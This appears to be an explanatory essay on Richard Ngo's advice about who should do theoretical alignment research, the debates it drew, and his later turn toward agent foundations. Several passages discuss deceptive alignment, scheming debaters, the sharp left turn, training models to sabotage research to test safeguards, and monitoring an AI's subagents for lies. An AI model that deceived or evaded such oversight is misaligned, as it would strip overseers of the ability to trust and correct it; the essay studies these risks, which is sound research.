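# Richard Ngo on who should do theoretical alignment research

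## What Ngo advised newcomers in 2023, and why

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. People in the field disagree about how much of this research should be theoretical and who is able to do it. In a May 2023 post for people starting their careers, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and philosopher, advised getting practical experience with neural networks early. By 2026 he had come to regard a push in that direction as a mistake.

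Ngo spent two years as a research engineer on the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then a year on doctoral study in the philosophy of machine learning before joining OpenAI in 2021, as he and Rob Wiblin recounted on *The 80,000 Hours Podcast* in late 2022. He designed AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course of readings and weekly group discussions that was on its third cohort when Filan (2022) interviewed him for *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks.) He has since left OpenAI and works independently, according to the podcast Manifold.

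### Three kinds of alignment research

Empirical work means experiments on trained neural networks. For example, a team might train a language model to criticise written answers, then measure whether the criticisms help human judges find more errors. Alignment theory, in Ngo's words, means "finding formal frameworks we can use to reason about advanced AI", and theorists produce definitions and theorems. Conceptual research is informal argument about AI and its risks, and it yields neither code nor theorems. An example is an essay on whether an AI system would come to understand its own situation gradually or all at once.

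The 80,000 Hours career guide *AI safety technical research* divides the field differently. It places technical safety work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical and counts conceptual argument as theory. A reader who applies that usage to Ngo will mistake his warnings about conceptual research for warnings about mathematics.

### The advice

In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo (2023) wrote that the best machine learning and alignment research engages heavily with neural networks, with only a few exceptions. He advised even theoretically inclined people to learn to code and plan to work with models regularly.

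Ngo's strongest warning was about conceptual research, which he saw many junior researchers wanting to do. He advised them to assume that it is "useless until it cashes out in writing code or proving theorems", and that they will have to write the code or prove the theorems themselves. He thought that senior researchers with intuitions from hands-on experience could perhaps think mostly at a high level, but that junior researchers who planned to start that way would "predictably" drift away from useful work.

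Ngo allowed one main exception, threat modelling, which is the attempt to understand and forecast how AGI might lead to catastrophe. He originally explained in the post that threat modelling "forces a different type of concreteness", but later replaced that remark with a complaint that most threat modelling is not concrete enough to be useful.

A mathematician who proves a theorem about idealised agents meets Ngo's condition of cashing out as fully as an engineer who trains a model, so the post's sharpest warning applies to informal argument, not to mathematics.

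Research in general is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people or projects produce most of the value and the typical one produces little. Ngo separately cautioned that success in alignment theory is "even more heavy-tailed" than in the other directions he had described, because it seems to require "exceptional mathematical skills, a deep understanding of ML theory, and nuanced philosophical intuitions". Finding all of these in the same person is much rarer than finding any one of them. He hedged the claim and offered no data for it, and he did not tell people who lack one of these strengths to stay away.

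Ngo called three categories of research the most promising in the field: alignment theory, scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability. Scalable oversight uses more powerful models to produce better reward signals, the scores that steer a model's training. In his preferred version, debate, AI systems criticise one another's answers so that a human judge can assess work too hard to check unaided. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a network functions internally, for instance by finding the algorithm it uses for a particular task. He placed threat modelling, the conceptual work he was most willing to excuse, among areas he considered important but less central.

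The theoretical work that excited him most was varied:

- Paul Christiano's attempt to formalise heuristic arguments, the kind of reasoning that supports a conclusion without proving it.
- Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, and within it infra-Bayesianism, which extends probabilistic reasoning to agents whose hypotheses all fail to describe the world exactly.
- Several projects by Scott Garrabrant, including Cartesian frames, a formal account of the boundary between an agent and its environment, and finite factored sets, a way of inferring the order of events from the structure of a set of possibilities. He also named geometric rationality, Garrabrant's work on replacing ordinary averages with geometric ones in accounts of rational choice.

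Much of the work in Ngo's theory category belongs to agent foundations, the part of alignment theory that studies mathematically what an agent is and how it reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had historically done most of the work in this category. By 2023, Ngo thought MIRI's output had dropped significantly and that its research programme had been replaced by a handful of researchers following their own interests.

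Ngo was "not optimistic" that any of these lines of research would work out, but he recommended them because they address problems so fundamental that even partial success could matter a great deal. He drew his argument from the history of science, where the motions of the stars once seemed unrelated to events on earth, and variation in the beaks of finches turned out to bear on nearly all of biology. Alignment theory can look just as remote from modern machine learning, but in many domains a few principles explain a huge range of phenomena, and the hard part is finding a tractable way to approach them. A good question can therefore be worth more than a concrete result. He noted that asking for the best strategy in a formal two-player game is already a large part of inventing game theory.

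### The reasons behind it

Although Ngo ranked theory highly, he steered newcomers toward hands-on technical work. His reasoning started from personal fit, meaning what a person is good at and enjoys. He thought that the gap between a great fit and a mediocre one "swamps" the other differences in impact between most pairs of jobs in AGI safety. It follows that a ranking of research directions should count for less in a career choice than evidence about one's own fit.

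He recommended getting that evidence from work with fast feedback loops, where people learn within hours or days, rather than years, whether what they tried worked. Someone who replicates a published experiment, for example, soon finds out whether the code runs and whether the numbers match. After a few such projects, they know something about their own ability that they could not have learned by reading.

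Ngo also described alignment as "mentorship-constrained". He told people with little research experience to make finding the best possible mentor their main priority, if necessary outside alignment, since most of the best researchers did not yet work on it. He acknowledged that people can occasionally do great work alone, but said those who try should choose research with fast feedback, presumably to make up for not having a mentor.

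Newcomers to theory feel this shortage more. In *Careers in Alignment*, a reading for his course, Ngo reprinted the researcher Adam Gleave's observation that strong software engineers can typically learn to implement machine learning ideas. Learning to do theory, or to set the direction of machine learning research, tends to take a long time and require access to experienced researchers, in a doctoral programme or an industrial laboratory. 80,000 Hours also reports fewer jobs in theoretical safety work than in empirical work, especially for people who carry out research without leading it.

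Deep learning, by contrast, requires little preparation. Ngo told people from physics and mathematics, who often expect to spend a long time on foundations, that the field is much shallower than their own. He said that first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to begin and that coding skill matters more. He listed training programmes such as ARENA, which teaches the engineering side of alignment research, and suggested replicating papers and then trying to extend their results. Newcomers could learn many of the conceptual foundations of alignment along the way.

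Ngo gave Wiblin a further reason in 2022. Abstract arguments draw people to alignment, so the field selects for those who like abstraction and are less curious about how the latest result worked. They then underrate technical familiarity, which can spark insights or change how a person sees a phenomenon. This is an argument for correcting a bias in a particular group, so its strength depends on that bias persisting. Some months earlier, Ngo had told Filan that among the strongest criticisms of the field used to be that it didn't engage enough with machine learning, and that people had mostly addressed this.

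His last reason is that most research does not succeed, and he meant whole research directions as well as single projects. He therefore advised newcomers to look hard for the core intuition that explains why a direction will work.

Together, these premises give most people a reason not to start with theory, but they don't rule it out for anyone. People who should choose by fit, but can't quickly learn whether they are among the few who succeed at theory, will usually do better to start with work that shows them sooner whether they fit. 80,000 Hours suggests that people have a decent indication of fit for theoretical work if they could have entered a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science, had they aimed at it as undergraduates. That is demanding, but whole cohorts of graduate students meet that standard every year, and "exceptional" could easily suggest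 something rarer. The guide also mentions that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that hires theorists, was open in 2023 to people with no research background. It looked for creativity, experience with algorithms or proofs, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and long thought about alignment.

Ngo came closest to saying that theory is hard to evaluate in the 2023 post's passage on failure rates, where he warned that the lack of a core intuition "may be hidden under mathematics or complicated algorithms". He attached this risk to elaborate engineering as much as to proofs. His remark that theory often seems disconnected from modern machine learning is also relevant, because nobody can yet check a framework against existing systems if it has no link to them.

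### The test of a core intuition

*Intuitions about solving hard problems* (Ngo, 2022) gives a longer version of the advice to look for a core intuition. It proposes that someone who has made an important breakthrough should be able to explain the insight behind it in a compelling way. Listeners need not agree that the idea solves the problem, but it should be easy to persuade them that it is the type of idea that would be a big insight if true. Einstein's proposal that gravity is equivalent to acceleration easily meets this standard.

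Ngo gave counterexamples himself. Someone who heard Turing describe his abstract computing machine, before he had shown what it could do, might reasonably have wondered whether it was just a complicated mess. Physicists at first thought quantisation was a trick to make the equations work. Both cases are a problem for applying the test to theory, because they were formal ideas whose importance became clear only after much more work.

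He then applied the test to the alignment proposals of the day and found none sufficient for the hard version of the problem. One was Stuart Russell's idea that an AI system uncertain about human preferences will accept correction. Another was the hope that "myopic" systems, which care only about the near future, could be capable without having reasons to misbehave in the long run. Ngo objected that long-term competence requires long-term thinking, and that nobody knows how to keep such thinking from becoming goal-directed. In the 2023 post, he lists both ideas among the lines of research that newcomers overrate. In the interview with Filan, he made the same demand by asking which part of a proposal is "actually doing the work" of preventing bad outcomes.

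Ngo rated functional decision theory more highly. This theory, a product of agent foundations, holds that an agent should choose as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. He did not think it directly addressed alignment, but it had the level of insight he was looking for. He listed agent foundations as one possible source of new insights, along with the study of large models, human minds and how groups think. But he cautioned that the more abstract the work, the more careful a researcher must be for it to have any chance of succeeding. Experiments and engineering remained another route, since more advanced systems would provide more evidence.

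Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, commented under the post that the test seemed to push towards agent foundations. He took this as a sign of good faith because he had not expected that conclusion from Ngo. His surprise is understandable, since Ngo had told Filan only weeks earlier that MIRI studied systems so idealised that the insights might not apply to the first AGIs. Ngo had compared the approach to designing a train by asking what happens near the speed of light.

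Shimi also thought the test was too strict. He argued that great discoveries usually pass through steps that look wrong or unimpressive at the time, so a researcher who demanded a compelling insight at every stage would prevent the productive mistakes that lead to one. Ngo welcomed the objection and narrowed his aim. He mainly wanted researchers to distinguish "I have an insight that could solve this" from "I have little traction, but this is the best direction I know", because newcomers idealize established researchers and lose time working out which of these they mean. This narrower test is a good rule for describing one's research, but it helps much less in choosing what to research.

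Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology and AI, made a different objection in the same thread. He wrote that alignment is an engineering task, and that engineers reached space by improving and combining many components, without any special insight. Ngo had conceded in the post that, with enough caution, existing methods might yield aligned systems able to solve the rest of the problem.

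In a footnote, Ngo introduced the term "ontology", which became central to his later writing. An ontology here is the set of basic concepts through which a person or research community understands its subject. He compared thinking within an ontology to normal research in a scientific field, and reasoning about different ontologies to philosophy or paradigm-breaking research. He suspected that generating and merging ontologies is the hardest part of human thought.

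### The 2022 list of conceptual projects

Ngo published *Some conceptual alignment research projects* in August 2022, eight months before he told juniors to presume conceptual research useless. It lists 26 projects he wanted people to do. Fourteen are blog posts, on topics such as whether AI systems will become aware of their situation gradually or suddenly. Five are papers, one could be either a post or a paper, and one is a mathematical comparison of two ways of training a model. The rest include a takeover scenario, a set of exercises and a list of papers for new engineers to replicate.

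The papers fit the later warning well. Ngo wanted one to restate deceptive alignment in the language of machine learning, with toy examples that others could run. Deceptive alignment is the worry that a model might behave well in training only to protect its own goals. Another paper was to formalize rewards that depend on a network's internal state. Some of the blog posts might count as threat modelling, but many would not. For example, a post on the practical implications of someone else's impossibility theorem contains neither code nor a new proof.

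The difference is partly in the audience. Ngo offered the list to anyone who wanted to try, and expected most items to be time-consuming, whereas the 2023 warning addresses juniors who plan a career of such work. He also had a specific use for the list. He told Wiblin that the field had done "a surprisingly bad job" of tying its high-level concepts to machine learning, and that he hoped to make his own arguments concrete enough for experiments to begin. He described his method to Filan as bungee jumping, in which he climbs as high as possible in abstraction, drops to touch the ground, and carries what he finds back up. Still, if a newcomer had written one of the fourteen posts at Ngo's invitation in 2022, his advice the following May would have been to presume it useless until somebody, probably the newcomer, turned it into code or a theorem.

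## The case for theory, and for more people attempting it

Ngo posted his advice on the EA Forum, where people in the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good, and on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community, whose members study how to reason well and have long argued about AI risk. Readers replied on both. On the EA Forum, a moderator, Lizka, picked out the passage about getting hands-on with neural networks and asked to hear from people who disagreed. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that it seemed "strongly true". Lizka was inclined to agree, but remembered hearing someone defend roughly the opposite claim and couldn't recall the arguments.

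Ngo expected "more rationalist-type people" to disagree, and said they heavily overestimate the kinds of conceptual research he was warning about. Arthur Conmy, who also works on interpretability, knew of no writing that directly contradicted the passage. He offered a 2022 essay by Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, as the closest example. Nobody in that thread argued against the advice. Commenters on LessWrong objected mostly to particular entries in Ngo's lists of promising and unpromising research.

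### Soares on the problem most plans avoid

Soares (2022) reviewed a series of research proposals in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* and explained why he thought the field was neglecting a difficulty he called the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to generalise to many new areas at once, but that the properties that had kept the system well behaved will generalise far less well, and many of them will break.

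His analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced humans whose abilities carried over to new conditions, so that they could do physics and reach the moon. But their "alignment" with natural selection did not carry over, since they never came to care about leaving as many descendants as possible and they invented contraception.

If Soares is right, researchers learn less from experiments on current models than they seem to, because those experiments all take place before the turn. A training method could pass every test a laboratory can run and still fail afterwards. The argument depends on the turn being sharp, though. If alignment got worse gradually as models improved, researchers could track the change from one model to the next and study its cause, which is the sort of work Ngo was recommending.

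Soares complained that people were working on the wrong problems, but he was not defending theory in general. One proposal he criticised, eliciting latent knowledge, came from theorists at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Another was an admittedly simplified version of what someone with technical intuitions like Ngo's might suggest. In the companion post *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that working out how to aim an AGI at all looked harder to him than working out where to aim it, and that almost nobody was focusing on the most central technical challenges. He also called it "flatly false" that he was pessimistic because he thought alignment extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. He thought too few people were attempting the central problems, whereas Ngo had warned that few of those who try theory will succeed.

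### Natural abstractions and Ngo's correction

One entry on Ngo's list of directions to avoid was John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, proposes that the world's structure leads very different minds to the same high-level concepts. For example, the temperature of a gas affects things far away, while the positions of its individual molecules have almost no effect at that distance. Any mind that has to predict the world efficiently will therefore end up with something like the concept of temperature. If the same holds for the concepts people use to describe what they value, researchers might be able to find those concepts inside an AI system and use them to direct it.

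Ngo originally wrote that he did not recommend the listed directions, because he had seen "compelling critiques" of their core intuitions and no compelling defence. A LessWrong commenter went back to the two critiques of natural abstractions that he had linked. The first faulted several details, but its writers considered abstractions an important direction for alignment and identified at least four ways they might help. The second came from someone who had independently developed the same hope at MIRI and called it "a fine dream". This critic had worked through Wentworth's writing hoping that Wentworth would get further.

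The commenter concluded that both critics found the core intuition promising and saw the weaknesses elsewhere. So by Ngo's own standards, natural abstractions might be a better than average choice for a newcomer. Ngo replied, "Good point. Will edit." The post now describes the listed directions as "overrated by many newcomers to the field".

The new wording makes a much weaker claim. Ngo had said that the idea failed his main test of a research direction. He now says only that many newcomers overrate it, which could be true of a very good idea. He still kept natural abstractions on the list. The commenter agreed with most of his priorities and did not discuss how much talent theory requires.

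Another commenter argued that alignment will need some theory of abstraction even if Wentworth's hypothesis is unnecessary. Anyone who predicts an AI system's behaviour from its internal state has to simplify an enormous amount of detail, and needs to know whether the simplification has kept what matters. The commenter wondered whether a sufficiently direct version of this work would just be mechanistic interpretability. Ngo had similarly expected in the post that the boundaries between his categories would blur as research progressed.

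### The exchange over debate

Of the oversight methods, Ngo most often recommended debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. Debate's main critic on LessWrong was almost certainly Joe Collman, an alignment researcher. Another commenter in the thread called the critic "Joe", and Collman later raised the same objections in the same style in comments gathered in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*.

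Collman thought it fairly clearly false that debate could itself be the basis of a solution. The method relies on AI systems that are trying to win the debate, but nothing in it guarantees that training will produce such systems. He was less sure about whether debate will work for long enough to help researchers make progress towards a solution, but saw no good argument that it would become useful before it became dangerous. He guessed that systems trained this way would become deceptive at a lower level of capability than systems built on some rival approaches.

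He therefore told newcomers to think about debate for a while, work out what assumptions it requires, notice that making those assumptions hold is the hard part, and then work on that.

One reply suggested training an AI system to use interpretability tools to expose deception by another system. Collman thought this was circular. The tools might enable the first system to expose deception, but developers would still have to ensure that it reliably did so, and getting AI systems to reliably do what developers want is the original problem. The next objection was that these arguments concerned the limit and might not apply to systems just smart enough to automate alignment research. Collman agreed that this was the question to settle, but guessed that the work likely to settle it would not look like work on debate. He predicted that the world "won't be short of debate schemes" but will lack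 principled arguments for applying them safely.

Ngo did not accept the division into two claims. He defined an alignment solution as anything that aligns an AGI capable of solving alignment for its successor, so debate does not have to work for arbitrarily powerful systems. "We need to get to the moon, not to Andromeda," he wrote. Collman answered that they needed to get to the moon safely, and that nobody knew when the rocket would explode or whether reaching the moon would teach them when the next one would. Collman supported work on debate that looked for a principled answer, though he expected it to quickly move beyond the specifics of debate.

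Much of this disagreement depends on whether experiments can show where debate stops working. Fabien Roger, another alignment researcher, told Collman in a later exchange that to some extent they can. He argued that if training explores a wide enough range of behaviour, even a scheming debater has to be as convincing as it can on most questions, because training would remove any other behaviour. Researchers could test the remaining assumptions by training models to sabotage research in fields similar to alignment and checking whether the safeguards work. Such tests would directly address the question Collman had reserved for more fundamental work, although they would only cover sabotage that researchers know how to produce.

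Collman also doubted methods like debate because he guessed that most technical safety work does more harm than good. He thought it fixes some failures but leaves fatal ones in place, and weakens the will to demand stronger measures. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that by the same reasoning, most safety work in other fields, such as putting seat belts in cars, would be harmful too. Collman accepted that safety work elsewhere had usually reduced risk, but thought AI differed because current research agendas would not remove every catastrophic failure in the time available.

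### Why definitions might have to come first

Wentworth gave a general argument for theory in *Why Agent Foundations? An Overly Abstract Explanation* (2022), starting from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking what it stands for once people optimise hard for it. If developers reward an AI system whenever a human approves of its answer, approval is a fair stand-in for truth at first, but a capable enough system will find answers that win approval without being true. Powerful AI will optimise very hard, so approximate measures that seem fine today will fail.

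Wentworth thinks that Goodhart's law has exceptions, which he calls "True Names". These are mathematical definitions that capture a concept so exactly that they hold up however hard anyone optimises against them. His example is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Suppose X is a secret and Y is everything an eavesdropper can observe. If their mutual information is zero, the eavesdropper can't learn anything about X from Y, however clever they are. Zero correlation, a cruder test, doesn't guarantee this. If X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y is X squared, their correlation is zero, but anyone who sees Y knows whether X is 0.

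On this view, agent foundations is the search for equally exact definitions of concepts such as goals, optimisation and agents. It is an open question whether each concept has one. Collman, who shared Wentworth's preference for fundamentals, wrote in the thread on debate that he saw no reason to expect a True Name for deception. Without one, an AI system trained to detect deception would learn to catch whatever fitted its developers' definition, and people would remain exposed to other kinds of deception.

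Vanessa Kosoy wants theorems about how learning agents behave. In *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* (2018), she built on learning theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with how well an algorithm can do from limited experience. One of its central quantities is regret. For an agent π in an environment μ,

R(π, μ) = V*(μ) − V(π, μ)

Here V*(μ) is the highest expected utility that any agent could achieve in that environment, and V(π, μ) is what this agent achieves. A regret bound is a proof that R stays small across a class of environments, even though the agent doesn't initially know which one it is in. If utility represents what the user values, a regret bound is a precise statement that the agent serves the user well.

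Standard bounds usually assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Real environments contain what Kosoy calls traps, actions that do permanent damage, and an agent cannot safely learn about them by trying them. In one line of work, she proves a bound for an agent that can hand decisions to a human adviser who knows how to avoid traps. Infra-Bayesianism, which she helped develop, addresses a second gap, the case where none of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true.

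This kind of mathematics can reveal a missing assumption before anyone builds the system. A theorem protects people only if the real system meets its assumptions, so somebody still has to connect the proofs to the networks that companies train. Wentworth and Kosoy both give reasons to value theory more highly, but neither argument implies that theory is easy, and work on Kosoy's agenda requires strong mathematicians.

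### Whether theory needs exceptional people

Nobody in the two comment threads disputed Ngo's claim that success in theory seems to require a rare combination of talents. Accounts of how theorists work do more to weaken that claim, because they are evidence about whether an ordinary newcomer can learn to do theory.

Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, wrote one such account in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* (2022). He says theorists form hypotheses and test them in quick cycles, much as experimenters do, but use toy examples and thought experiments for the tests.

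ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge shows how quick a cycle can be. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners watch through a camera. They want the system to tell them honestly whether the diamond is still there, even if a thief has tampered with the camera. One researcher proposes training it on cases in which humans can check the answer. Another looks for a way this could fail and soon finds that the system might learn to report what a human watching the camera would believe. Those reports would match the honest answers in training but would be wrong when a thief fools the camera.

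The first researcher has learned within minutes, without running any code, that the proposal is inadequate. Ngo steered newcomers towards fast feedback, and this is a kind of fast feedback, but it is better for rejecting ideas than for confirming them. A proposal may survive an afternoon of counterexamples only because nobody thought of the right one, and a beginner without a mentor will often miss objections that an experienced theorist would see immediately.

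Wentworth addressed another barrier in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He reported making about $90,000 a year while setting his own research agenda, and described a field that had not yet settled on its basic questions. Such a field has no standard body of technique to master first, so formal credentials are less of a barrier. But newcomers must find their own direction, and the ability to do that may be rarer than the ability to pass examinations. An independent researcher who commented on Ngo's post expected most people to give up on this once they discover how hard it is to work without feedback, and to move towards empirical areas such as interpretability, which have ready-made tools and examples to follow.

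People who want more work on the hardest problems also disagree about how hard those problems are. Soares denied that technical difficulty was the source of his pessimism. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* presumes that technical alignment is "probably more difficult than anything humanity has ever done", and discourages readers who are mainly looking for a job. Both Soares and this guide describe the central problems as badly neglected, but only Soares's view offers much encouragement to capable people who doubt that they are exceptional.

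Experience with training programmes suggests that success is rare. Adam Shimi, who had commented on Ngo's 2022 essay, ran an incubator called Refine for people trying to start new approaches to alignment. Collman rated Refine more highly than Shimi did, but he expected very few participants in any such programme to find a genuinely new direction, even if the organisers did everything right. He thought the most common success would be a variation on an existing approach. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another alignment researcher, agreed that the standard should be lower, and suggested asking whether participants were well on the way to developing promising directions.

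Low odds of success can discourage an individual and still give the field a reason to want more attempts. Suppose that each newcomer to theory has an independent 1% chance of an important success, and that nobody can tell in advance who will succeed. Ten newcomers then have about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, and a hundred have about a 63% chance. But in a field short of mentors, later newcomers would probably get less help and have a lower chance of success than the first.

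## How Ngo's own view changed by 2026

By 2026, Ngo was calling himself an agent foundations researcher. He wrote that he had been fairly dismissive of the subject during his first five years in AI safety, and had taken it up only two years before, "despite lacking a strong mathematical background". His 2022 interviews show this dismissiveness more than the 2023 post, which already ranked theory highly. In a comment under *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (Ngo, 2026), he said he left OpenAI mainly because it dissolved the team led by Miles Brundage, and that he could have stayed, but with much less research freedom.

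### A theory of agents made of agents

After leaving, Ngo spent most of his time on what he called a scale-free theory of intelligent agency. Such a theory applies at many levels, such as a single drive within a person, the whole person and a company. Standard theories describe an agent as having one set of beliefs and one set of goals. Ngo wants to describe it by how its subagents, the smaller agents that make it up, interact. He argues that the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal, so any goal that can learn from experience will learn to avoid or win such conflicts. Game theory can describe bargaining between separate agents, but he thought the theories of single minds he was drawing on could not yet describe bargaining between goals inside one mind.

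His plan has four steps, and he was working on the first, turning the theory into mathematics. He wanted the theory to explain oddities of language models, such as the Waluigi effect, in which training a chatbot to play a well-behaved character seems to make the opposite character easier to bring out. He also wanted it to solve old puzzles in agent foundations.

One of these is the five-and-ten problem. An agent that can reason about its own program must take either $5 or $10. It looks for a proof of what each choice would earn and then makes the better choice. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". An agent that found a proof of P would take the $5. The second half of P would then be true by default, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. The agent can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true. By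 Löb's theorem, it can then prove P itself, so an agent that finds this proof first will take the $5. Ngo imagined giving the calculation for each choice to a separate subagent. The whole agent would choose correctly only if the subagents reasoned about each other in the right way, and he hoped a scale-free theory would specify how.

The second step is to search a neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) for the patterns of interaction that the theory predicts. Ngo compared this to a 2022 experiment in which Collin Burns and colleagues searched for a network's beliefs using the rule that the probabilities it gives to a statement and its negation should add up to one. A theory of agency might supply similar rules for finding subagents.

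Researchers would then work out how each subagent tends to behave and build a map of the system's motivations. In Ngo's hypothetical example, the top-level subagents predict 80% of the variation in an AI system's choices and the next level down predicts 80% of what remains, so the two levels together account for 96%.

The last step is to monitor the subagents for lies and unusual behaviour. Ngo acknowledged that low-level subagents might combine to produce behaviour that the higher-level ones gave no sign of, but he expected that even a significantly superhuman system would find it hard to contort its thinking like this on purpose.

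Ngo wrote the plan down because people kept asking how the theory would help with alignment. He said he would work on the first step even if he expected the other three to fail, because he has "a strong heuristic that pursuing fundamental knowledge is good". Reasoning backwards from an ambitious goal to the usefulness of a scientific advance felt "pretty silly" to him.

This fits his 2023 demand that ideas lead to code or theorems, since the first step should produce theorems. He was also building on geometric rationality, one of the theories he had recommended to newcomers. His view had changed more since 2022, when he asked which part of a proposal would actually prevent bad outcomes. He can still answer that question for his own research, but he no longer thinks the research depends on the answer.

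One reader expected current neural networks to be "kludgy messes" without a neat subagent structure. If so, the plan would fail at the second step even if the mathematics succeeded. Another replied that if AI systems converge on such a structure as they become more powerful, today's language models should already show traces of it. Researchers can check this only once they have a theory precise enough for them to know what to look for.

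Another critic thought a simple scale-free theory would leave out much of what people want to predict. It might explain why ants in a colony cooperate, since natural selection acts on them together, but it wouldn't explain how millions of people build a country that starts a space programme.

### The trouble with machine learning's concepts

Ngo's clearest reversal came in February 2026. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Ngo, 2026), he argued that alignment researchers had wasted time, and sometimes confused themselves, by translating their ideas into the concepts of mainstream machine learning (ML).

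In the older ML ontology, developers gave an AI system its goals by writing a reward function. Even the idea of instructing it in ordinary language did not fit this ontology, and situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as the fact that it is an AI system in training, did not fit either. Alignment researchers discussed both ideas early, and both turned out to describe language models well. ML researchers have since adopted them, but Ngo thinks most would give confused answers if asked why models follow instructions or how situational awareness develops.

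His main example of a bad translation is "goal misgeneralization", a term for what happens when a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting. Suppose an agent learns a video game in which a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. If testers move the coin, the agent may run past it to the right. The term implies that the agent generalised incorrectly from its training. But "get the coin" and "go right" both fit the training data, so that data alone doesn't make either one correct. Ngo objects that the term hides a deeper problem, the lack of a well-defined notion of correct generalisation.

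He was less sure about Owain Evans's work on "out-of-context reasoning", in which models use facts from their training data that don't appear in the prompt. He conceded that putting an alignment idea in ML terms seems to have led to interesting experiments in that case.

Ngo included his own work in the criticism. The main goal of his paper *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* had been, more or less, to make alignment concepts understandable to ML researchers, a goal he now valued much less. In 2022 he had complained to Wiblin that the field was surprisingly bad at connecting its ideas to machine learning. In 2026 he wrote that he, Open Philanthropy (a major funder of AI safety work) and other groups had made "a significant mistake" by pushing hard for engagement with the ML ontology.

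He still credited mainstream ML researchers with making alignment researchers more precise and better grounded in the existing literature. But he thought early exposure to ML thinking harms ideas that are still fragile, so his advice was about when to engage with it. On Manifold, he suggested that physicists can insist on precision because they have understood their subject so well for so long. He saw very few academic communities even trying to be precise about the most interesting questions.

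Ngo then applied the argument to AI safety itself, and most of the readers' disagreement was about this part. He thinks many of the field's current concepts, including "scheming" and "AGI timelines", are too vague or confused to think clearly with. He also thinks the people with important new ideas mostly work outside the organisations that have most of the money and jobs. He named as examples MIRI's former agent foundations team and several writers who understand language models through the personas the models adopt.

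In the comments on *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, called the persona ideas "unfalsifiable just so stories". He was cynical about typical safety work at AI companies but thought it did more good than the persona ideas, because the alignment of current models matters directly if they will soon help to build their successors. Another reader replied that the persona view had probably guided Evans's experiments. If so, the view has produced something that others can test.

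Bronson Schoen, another safety researcher, objected that the researchers he knew did not treat scheming as a yes-or-no property. He also didn't think it was realistic to delay empirical work until there was a scientific understanding of honesty. This is a strong objection to any demand that concepts come before experiments, although Ngo can reply that experiments built on a bad concept may mislead people, as he thinks happened with goal misgeneralization.

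### A different ranking of research

By the end of August 2026, Ngo had published the first two posts of a planned five-part history of the alignment field. Much of it concerns how researchers at AI companies, through work they called alignment, helped make models more capable. He also called agent foundations the only subfield of alignment that consistently aims at scientific progress, and therefore the only one he considers reliably good to promote in general. He thought that parts of mechanistic interpretability might lead to similar understanding, but that their effects depend heavily on the judgement of the people involved.

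Ngo's opinion of scalable oversight, the third category he favoured in 2023, has fallen the most. In *What just happened?*, he predicted that most work on it would help train current models but would not scale well enough to oversee much more capable ones. He still considered debate the only approach to oversight with substantial theoretical results. But he had seen nothing in it that struck him as a significant insight, and he had not yet tried to evaluate its most mathematical version.

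He also explained why agent foundations might matter for the AI that companies are building. Paul Christiano had used "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI built without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Ngo agrees that events have supported Christiano's expectation that this could happen, but he thinks Christiano overlooked the possibility that developers would build AGI without understanding intelligence and still use such an understanding to align it. This possibility is why agent foundations now excites Ngo as a way to align AGI based on neural networks. It also answers his old complaint that MIRI's idealised agents might have little to do with the first AGIs, provided that someone can complete the second step of his plan by connecting the mathematics to real networks.

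In 2023, Ngo told newcomers to put the most weight on personal fit. He now considers research robustly valuable insofar as it aims at deep scientific understanding and is done by people of high integrity. He judges integrity by whether people are willing to criticise the powerful when few others will, and sometimes to give up money, prestige or power. He also wants people to choose research as though they were choosing for many others as well as themselves, which favours research that rewards deep investigation over research that merely seems helpful at the margin.

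### Objections to the turn

One reader who shared Ngo's low opinion of current safety work doubted that agent foundations was any better. The reader argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those in physics, so any such theory will depend on wildly unrealistic assumptions. Ngo asked whether the reader would have said the same about motion before Newton, life before Darwin or mathematical reasoning before Turing. The best theories are so simple that almost nobody can imagine them in advance, which makes it hard to tell a messy subject from one that people don't yet understand. His examples are all successes, so they show that a subject can look hopeless and still have a simple theory, but not how often this happens. Ngo granted that some fields have remained messy.

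Another reader pointed out that commercial steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics and gave scientists something to measure. A reply noted that James Watt's improved engine relied on Joseph Black's earlier discoveries about heat. But Black was an experimenter, so the example supports basic science more than mathematical theory.

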